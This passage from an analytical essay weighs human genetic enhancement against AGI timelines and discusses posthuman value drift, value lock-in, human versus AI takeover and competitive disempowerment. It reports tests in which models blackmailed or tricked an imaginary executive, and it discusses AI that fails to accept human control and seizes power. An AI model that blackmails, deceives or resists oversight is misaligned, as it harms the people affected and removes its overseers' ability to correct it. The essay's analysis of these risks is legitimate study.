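He is also wary of editing personality. In the discussion of kh's post, he says this means "messing with values in ways you don't understand", and that parents or governments might want obedient children. He would probably allow changes within the normal range. His caution is sensible, but it rules out the most direct way to make sure enhanced people are kind.

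### Whether human values come by default

The dispute is about whether enhanced people would inherit human values without anyone instilling them. Yudkowsky, Soares and kh think they mostly would. Millidge thinks the values people inherit by default are largely selfish, and that the better human values have to be taught.

An example with invented numbers shows why the starting distance matters. Suppose an enhanced person's values start 2 units away from acceptable ones and nobody can correct them. If an AI starts 100 units away, its designers have to remove 98% of the error to match her. If it starts 10 units away, they have to remove 80%. Millidge's table is about how much error people can remove, so it would settle the argument only if both kinds of mind started about equally far away.

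His claim that morals are cultural doesn't give the AI an advantage, because enhanced children would grow up in the same culture. They would probably also have the sympathy and attachment that most children are born with. An AI might understand morality perfectly without caring about it, just as the ethics professors who disapproved of eating meat often ate it anyway. In tests from 2025 that Mother Jones describes, five leading models tried to blackmail or trick an imaginary executive in more than 75% of simulations. Those models are old now, but they had been trained on a great deal of moral philosophy.

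However, small changes to the brain can change a person's values, which weakens kh's principle that similar beings have similar values. Dopamine drugs change brain chemistry only slightly, yet some patients who take them become compulsive gamblers. Genetic differences linked to intelligence also seem to shift political beliefs a little, even between siblings. Small differences like these would hardly matter in someone whose IQ was 10 points higher than her parents'. But only about one person in a trillion would be seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, so probably nobody like that has ever lived, and studies of existing people can't show whether such a person would care about the rest of us.

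The default assumption is therefore reasonable for modest enhancement but much weaker for the kind Benson-Tilsen thinks is necessary. Even if it holds, enhanced people would have only ordinary human motives. An enhanced person who gave other people's gains a weight of 0.33, as the average Swiss student does, would have inherited human values but might still do great harm if she had enough power.

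### Embryo selection and gene editing in 2026

Parents can already choose embryos by predicted intelligence, although the gains are small. The best-known company is Nucleus Genomics, which scores embryos a couple has produced through IVF. In September 2026 it announced a new model, advertising a difference of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Choosing the best of ten instead of an average embryo gains about 7 points, and choosing the best of five gains about 5. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated these gains at about 3 and 2.5 points.

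Nucleus's figures imply that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 4.65 points. If the predictions follow a bell curve, we can use this to calculate the expected gain from larger batches.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain over an average embryo |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points |
| 10 | 7 points |
| 100 | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 15 points |
| 10 billion | 30 points |

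Choosing once among embryos will therefore never produce the people Yudkowsky wants. Even the small gains are in doubt. A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that doctors should not yet use this kind of screening. Customers are still buying it. In *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, CBS News (2026) interviewed a woman who had paid about $10,000, mainly in the hope of having a healthy baby.

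Larger gains would require editing many genes or repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory. Benson-Tilsen calculates that a process strong enough to shift the genetic score by 10 standard deviations would raise IQ by about 50 points, because existing scores have a correlation of roughly a third with measured IQ. Millidge warns that such calculations assume that the effects of genes add up, which may not hold at the extremes. The main obstacle is that nobody fully knows how to give these cells the chemical marks on their DNA that they need to develop into a healthy baby. Scientists have made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice, but not yet in humans.

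Mother Jones reports that editing embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia and China, though China's new 2025 rules may lead it to allow this. The rival companies Preventive and Manhattan Genomics say they want only to prevent disease. Preventive started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. Bootstrap Bio, which openly hoped to raise intelligence, has closed for lack of money.

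Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the prospects are worse. Benson-Tilsen thinks editing genes in an adult brain might add two or three standard deviations at best. Brain implants would probably need over a million connections to improve problem-solving much. When he wrote, they had fewer than 10,000, and the electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded.

### Which would come first

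Millidge expects the technology for his enhanced generation to take 15 to 30 years, after which the children would need at least 20 years to grow up. He adds some time for them to solve anything and estimates a total of roughly 40 to 50 years, or about 2065 to 2075.

Forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything.

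Their main evidence is that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues attribute most of this to AI, which they think has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. Because their forecast changed so much in that time, it could change again. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

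These differences hardly matter for enhancement. A child from an embryo chosen this month will be born in 2027. If AGI arrives twenty years later than forecast, she will be 20 by then, and probably about 5 IQ points smarter than she would otherwise have been.

Enhanced humans could therefore come first only if AI stalled or governments stopped it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against AI companies, and they want those companies shut down first. Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about timing because he thinks AGI could still be many decades away.

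The halt would have to last a long time. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could develop strong genetic enhancement in 5 to 10 years. The children would then need 20 years to grow up, for a total of 25 to 30 years. Millidge's estimate would make it at least 40. During that time, the people enforcing the halt would be no smarter and no less self-interested than people are now.

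## What AGI could do to values in a posthuman future

If AGI comes before radical enhancement, as current forecasts imply, AI will probably invent the drugs, implants and gene edits that turn people into posthumans. It will also run much of the economy they live in. What posthumans want may then depend less on any one treatment than on how people use AI. AI could keep helping people change their values until nobody alive today would recognise them, or it could preserve one set of values more or less forever. A few people could use it to impose their own values on everyone else. Or competition might determine which values last, without anyone choosing them.

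### When AI follows wishes it can change

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, starts by assuming that alignment succeeds, so that superintelligent AI pursues whatever people want and keeps studying them to find out what that is. But persuasive AI, better drugs, implants and genetic engineering also make people's wants easy to alter. He compares the result to fixing a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points. The car's own movement turns the vane, so the vane no longer indicates much about the wind.

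The first changes might be welcome. Dearnaley expects most people to support removing any genes found to cause psychopathy. He also imagines editing people so that they could dehumanise only enemies who had already dehumanised somebody, which might make wars much rarer. After each change, the AI would serve a population with slightly different wishes, and that population would choose the next change. As with Gandhi's pills, a majority could approve every change, and the result could still horrify the people who approved the first one.

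Dearnaley expects values to end up far from where they began. He guesses that they can vary in about a billion ways, and that fads, mistakes and short-term convenience would push them in more or less random directions. If each of *n* changes moves values a distance *s* in a random direction, they typically end up *s*√*n* from their starting point, so 10,000 changes of 1 unit would typically move them 100 units. With so many possible directions, later changes almost never undo earlier ones.

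Making smaller changes only slows the drift. Changes half as large would take four times as many steps to cover the same distance. A steady pull back toward the starting point limits the drift much better. If people undid 1% of the accumulated distance before each new change, their values would typically stay about 7 units from where they started, however many changes they made.

Self-interest is a simpler case because the weight a person gives to other people is one number. A hundred random changes of 0.02 would typically move it by about 0.2, so a society that began at 0.25 might end up near 0.45 or near 0.05. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect posthumans to be more selfish than people are now, although the random changes would make their selfishness harder to predict.

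The changes might not be random, though. Dearnaley notes that an AI that aims to satisfy people has a reason to give them wants that are easy to satisfy. A steady push in one direction would move values much further than a random walk. Dearnaley accepts that people might instead fix a few things they dislike about human nature and then stop. He puts the chance of losing everything he values about humanity through such changes in values at roughly 50%.

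Critics reply that a superintelligent AI would foresee the problem of value drift. They distinguish final values from instrumental ones. New facts can correct an instrumental value, such as an employer's distrust of foreigners based on the false belief that they are dishonest, but they give nobody a reason to stop wanting people to be happy. Critics conclude that an aligned AI would let instrumental values change and protect the final ones. At the very least, they argue, it could cure many diseases, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence and switch itself off, which would be better than letting values drift.

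Dearnaley answers that people's wants aren't clearly marked as final or instrumental. Evolution made people thirsty because water keeps them alive, but a dying man still wants a drink when water can't save him. Millions of people pay for Ozempic to weaken their own hunger. Many religious people have a final wish to change their other final wishes, so an AI that froze those wishes would be acting against what they want.

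The AI could foresee the drift, as the critics say, but foresight helps only if the AI judges changes by the right standard. An AI that serves whatever people want at the time is like the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' proof, which scores the future by the goals it will have then. It could predict every step of the drift and see nothing wrong with it. An AI that judged changes by what the earlier people would endorse after reflection would behave as the critics expect. So the outcome depends on which standard the AI's designers choose, perhaps without noticing, before the drift begins.

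Dearnaley tentatively proposes biasing the AI toward values that evolution could have produced. The AI would give weight to a group's values only if a species with those values could survive with Stone Age technology. Someone who merged with AI could keep her new abilities, but the AI would ignore any new wants that came from her implant. One strange result is that if society removed psychopathy, but psychopaths would have spread again under Stone Age conditions, the AI would have to keep considering what the missing psychopaths would have wanted.

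### Values that never change

The opposite danger is value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer be changed. No government has managed this. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, lasted 12. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) list the usual reasons regimes fall: foreign armies invade, rulers die, subordinates rebel, and new technology favours people with other values. They argue that AGI could remove all of these. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI officials that shared its goals would not die or rebel.

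Karnofsky's *Weak point in most important century: lock-in* adds that each generation replaces the last, which tends to change a society's values. Digital people, such as whole brain emulations, need not age or die, so this source of change could disappear. However, ageing may not shorten individual rulers' time in power by much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without it.

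Digital copies also make it surprisingly easy to protect stored values from accidents. Suppose a computer holds one digit of a file describing an institution's values, and the digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. If several computers hold the same digit, they can compare copies every year and restore any that disagree with the majority. The table shows how long the digit would last on average if the computers fail independently.

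| Copies | Chance per year that most are wrong | Average time until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 82 million years |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion years |

A meteor could destroy every computer in one building, so the copies would have to be far apart. Real systems also use more efficient codes than simple repetition.

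Even an accurately copied AI official has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting such systems often. For a difficult decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each one the relevant information in a different order and see whether they agree. If some philosophical argument kept changing their minds, the institution could ban it. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it didn't meet aliens.

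They are much less sure that anyone will build such a society. It would need well-aligned AI, overwhelming power, and leaders who wanted their values to last. This uncertainty is the best objection to predicting lock-in, but it is a weaker objection over long periods. A government could secure a few decades of stability for its own safety, then a few centuries, without ever deciding to rule forever. If the chance of permanent lock-in were 1% per century, it would be 63% over 10,000 years.

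Brain emulation would make value lock-in more precise. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think about gene editing, but a government could ask an emulation of its founder. However, human copies would make poor guardians of those values because so much of what people want is for themselves. For example, two copies of a selfish ruler would each want the palace. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI designed to guard the values to be more reliable.

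Merging with AI would probably make it harder to lock in values. An institution could reset an AI official to last year's version, though this may be wrong if the AI can suffer, but resetting a merged person would erase a year of her life. Human values also seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so it would be hard to fix a merged person's values in place while still letting her learn.

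### What a person commanding superintelligence would do

Lock-in is most frightening if one person chooses the values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares the two and leans toward thinking that human takeover would be worse, though he calls the work a rough note.

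Davidson expects an average AI to live up to human moral standards better than an average person, because the two get their motives differently. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does to some extent. AI developers reward their models for being helpful and honest, and can watch them far more closely than parents can watch a child.

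But Davidson expects people who would seize control of the world to be more narcissistic, ruthless and callous than average. Suppose 1% of people are extremely callous, and that they are 50 times as likely as anyone else to seize power given the chance. Then about a third of the people who seized power would be extremely callous. If enhancement reduced the number of such people sixfold, as in the earlier calculation about raising IQ by 50 points, that share would fall to about 8%. This would be a real benefit, but it wouldn't stop callous people from getting hold of superintelligence before the enhanced generation grows up.

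An AI that seized power would also be unusual, since its training must have failed in some way. Davidson thinks the training most likely failed to make it willing to accept human control, and that its other values might still be fairly good. People may also be more inclined to revenge and sadism, since an AI with merely strange goals would have no reason for either.

The weakest part of this argument is its picture of AI. Davidson extrapolated from the chatbots of early 2025, and he admits that developers will increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. An AI trained mostly to finish projects on time might use its power just to finish more projects. The blackmail tests from the same year give another reason to doubt that a model that behaves well in conversation will also behave well when it stands to lose something. There is also less evidence about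 AI than about people, since psychologists have studied callous people for decades but nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do with unlimited power.

Davidson also makes a more hopeful argument about human rulers. Selfish people often harm others to get something from them, and someone who already had everything would have less reason to. The woman in the earlier example got less from each extra unit she spent on herself and 0.01 from each unit she gave away, so she kept only 100 units out of a million. If she ruled the world, she would also stop robbing people once she had that much to spend.

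If her weight on other people were instead −0.01, she would slightly enjoy hurting them. She would still spend only 100 units on herself, but she would spend the other 999,900 on cruelty. At 0, she would keep the whole million for herself, though giving up half would reduce her satisfaction so little that almost any promise or flattery might persuade her to do it. So when selfish wants take few resources to satisfy, a ruler's selfishness matters less than whatever else she cares about, even slightly. That could be other people's happiness, but it could also be revenge, her religion or being remembered.

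Some selfish wants take a lot of resources, and emulation would add one that no dictator has been able to satisfy before, the want for copies of herself. If she wanted a million copies, each living on 100 units of resources, they would use 100 million units. She would have nothing left for anyone else, and might go back to taking from others.

Merging with AI would remove incompetence, one of the few limits on a bad ruler. Davidson considers stupid mistakes a very big part of the danger from human rulers, and thinks someone who followed AI advice could avoid them. But good advice would also help a cruel ruler be cruel more efficiently. Merging would reduce that danger only if it changed the ruler's motives, and the ruler would have to agree to that change.

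### Competition that nobody controls

Suppose nobody takes over and many posthumans and AIs have to compete. Over time, those who gain resources fastest will own most of the world, whatever the others intended. Imagine that misers reinvest everything and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while generous people give away a tenth of their returns and their wealth grows by 4.5%. If the misers start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 960 years and 99% after about 1,900, even though nobody has become greedier.

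In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala uses a 1967 experiment to illustrate how people could lose some of what they value. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to new dishes. The shortest strands copied themselves fastest. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because it no longer needed the parts that had helped it survive outside the dish. Sotala fears that people could lose friendship, play and music in the same way, because these were useful under constraints that technology is removing.

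He quotes Bostrom, who made the same argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*, on two ways this could happen. In the first, people merge with AI. A person uses one program to do her accounts, then others to choose her words and manage her life, because each does the job better than she can. Eventually she has handed over so much that nobody conscious is left. In the second, employers who can copy minds copy the most productive ones. Most of the future population could then be workers who do only dull, repetitive work, and everyone else could become a tiny minority even if they kept their values.

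The economist Robin Hanson expects machines to outcompete people for jobs but doesn't think this makes value drift much worse. Human cultures already have an enormous range of values, and emulated minds would inherit that flexibility. One reply is that people are still strongly inclined toward some values, such as love of their own children, and a designed AI need not have any of these inclinations. Emulations would inherit them, which makes emulations seem safer than other AI, but employers who can copy minds freely can pick out the few people in whom these inclinations are weakest.

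History offers some evidence that competition shapes values. Finnveden and colleagues note that farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and that people who had probably valued equality came to accept being ruled. This change could spread without farmers wanting it, because their societies grew larger and stronger than the others.

### Whether kindness can compete

Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that competition does not destroy everything good. Fierce competition produced human beings. People who cooperated could beat people who fought alone, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Competition also does not always reduce life to one efficient form. Plankton compete intensely in much the same water, yet there are a huge number of kinds.

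Millidge thinks values like ours appear only among competitors who have roughly equal power, can gain from each other, remember who cheated, and can't calculate everything. On his account, a rule like "do not steal" is a shortcut for people who can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. The Warwick students who scored highly on intelligence tests cooperated because they understood the rewards a little better than other students did. A posthuman who understood the rewards perfectly might have no use for the rule, and would cheat on the rare occasions when it was safe.

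Equality is another doubtful condition, since enhancement and AI could both create huge differences in power. Millidge replies that even the strongest individual may be weaker than everyone else combined, so the weaker ones can form alliances. That protects people only if they have something to contribute to an alliance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's talk doubts that competition after AGI would favour love, play and democracy, and raises merging and copying as alternatives. This is a serious problem for Millidge's view, because someone who can quickly make a loyal copy of herself has much less reason to befriend a stranger.

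Merging minds could produce cooperation without kindness. Millidge compares it to single cells joining to form animals. He hopes that a merged mind would need values with wide appeal, because nobody would join one that cared only about paperclips. He also wants people to take part through brain-computer interfaces. But an animal whose cells don't compete with each other may still eat other animals. Likewise, the members of a merged mind might stop being selfish toward each other while the mind gave no weight to outsiders' interests.

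Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* separates two problems that are often confused. The first is wasteful competition, such as an arms race. Everyone would be better off with fewer weapons and so has a reason to agree on limits, which better technology may make easier to enforce. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems like this. The second, harder problem is that bad values could win even if nobody wastes anything.

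The generous people in the earlier example might avoid this disadvantage by copying the misers, reinvesting everything for 2,000 years and then giving it all away. Alignment researchers call the idea that good people can copy their rivals in this way the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith lists several ways it could fail. Good people may refuse to lie or steal. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, or want to stop and think while others press ahead. And people who need help now can't wait 2,000 years for it.

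Carlsmith's most extreme example is a "locust", a being that wants only to grow and consume. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn nearly everything there to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse to do this and might fall behind. Bargaining with a locust is useless because it likes the waste. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, which would let whoever reached a galaxy first keep it. By that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith adds that locusts would have to be extremely intelligent, so their world might contain consciousness and knowledge, but he wouldn't want to bet that it would be good.

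### Governments that don't need people

Competition could change how states treat people long before anyone reaches another galaxy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans could lose control of the economy, politics and culture even if every AI does exactly what it is told. Its co-author David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an interview that once AI can do everything people do for less money, citizens would cost a government more than they contribute. All they could still do is campaign for a larger share of what AI produces. A democracy full of unemployed campaigners might then fall behind a country that restricted its citizens' rights.

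The argument assumes that governments have treated people well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments also have other reasons, and some people who can't work, such as the very old, do fairly well in rich democracies. But these people have relatives who can vote and pay taxes. It is less clear what would protect them if governments didn't need anyone else either.

The best reply is that people don't have to work to have influence. Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard for her children. The guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. People might similarly own AI systems that earned money and defended their interests. This could work as long as the law protected their property, but Duvenaud expects competition to erode the law, among other things.

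Enhancement gives people another way to stay useful, but probably not for long. Carlsmith expects biological human labour to eventually become hopelessly uncompetitive. A person who merged with AI to keep her job would have to replace more and more of herself as the machines improved, and would end up like Bostrom's outsourcer. An emulation could run on faster hardware, but it would still compete against AI that didn't have to use computing power to simulate a human brain.

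People who can't keep up would therefore depend on being wanted for their own sake. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a talk in which Richard Ngo proposed the relationship between parent and child as a model for dealings between very unequal beings. It's a good model of what ordinary people would need, because a baby has nothing to trade. But parents inherit a tendency to love their children, and nothing guarantees that posthumans would feel the same about ordinary people.

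### If individual values prove stable

If enhanced people kept their final values and turned down offers to change them, Dearnaley's feedback loop would have little effect on values, except when parents chose their children's genes. If people stopped dying and rarely had children, even this effect would mostly end.

AGI would make it easier to lock in values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might settle without anyone planning it if people lived indefinitely, technology stopped advancing and AI could serve any goal equally well. Whether this was good would depend on who held power at the time. A takeover also doesn't require anyone's values to change, since a person who would abuse superintelligence already has the motives to do so. Similarly, the misers in the example overtake the generous people because both groups keep behaving as they always have.

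The remedies for these dangers also conflict. Stopping locusts requires somebody powerful enough to do it. Sotala reports that Bostrom suggested a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that could control evolution. Sotala doubts it would work, and Carlsmith, who thinks the best futures need some limits on competition, is frightened by what enforcing them might involve. Davidson's would-be dictator wants to become a singleton. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would make it harder for one person to take over but would leave several powers competing.
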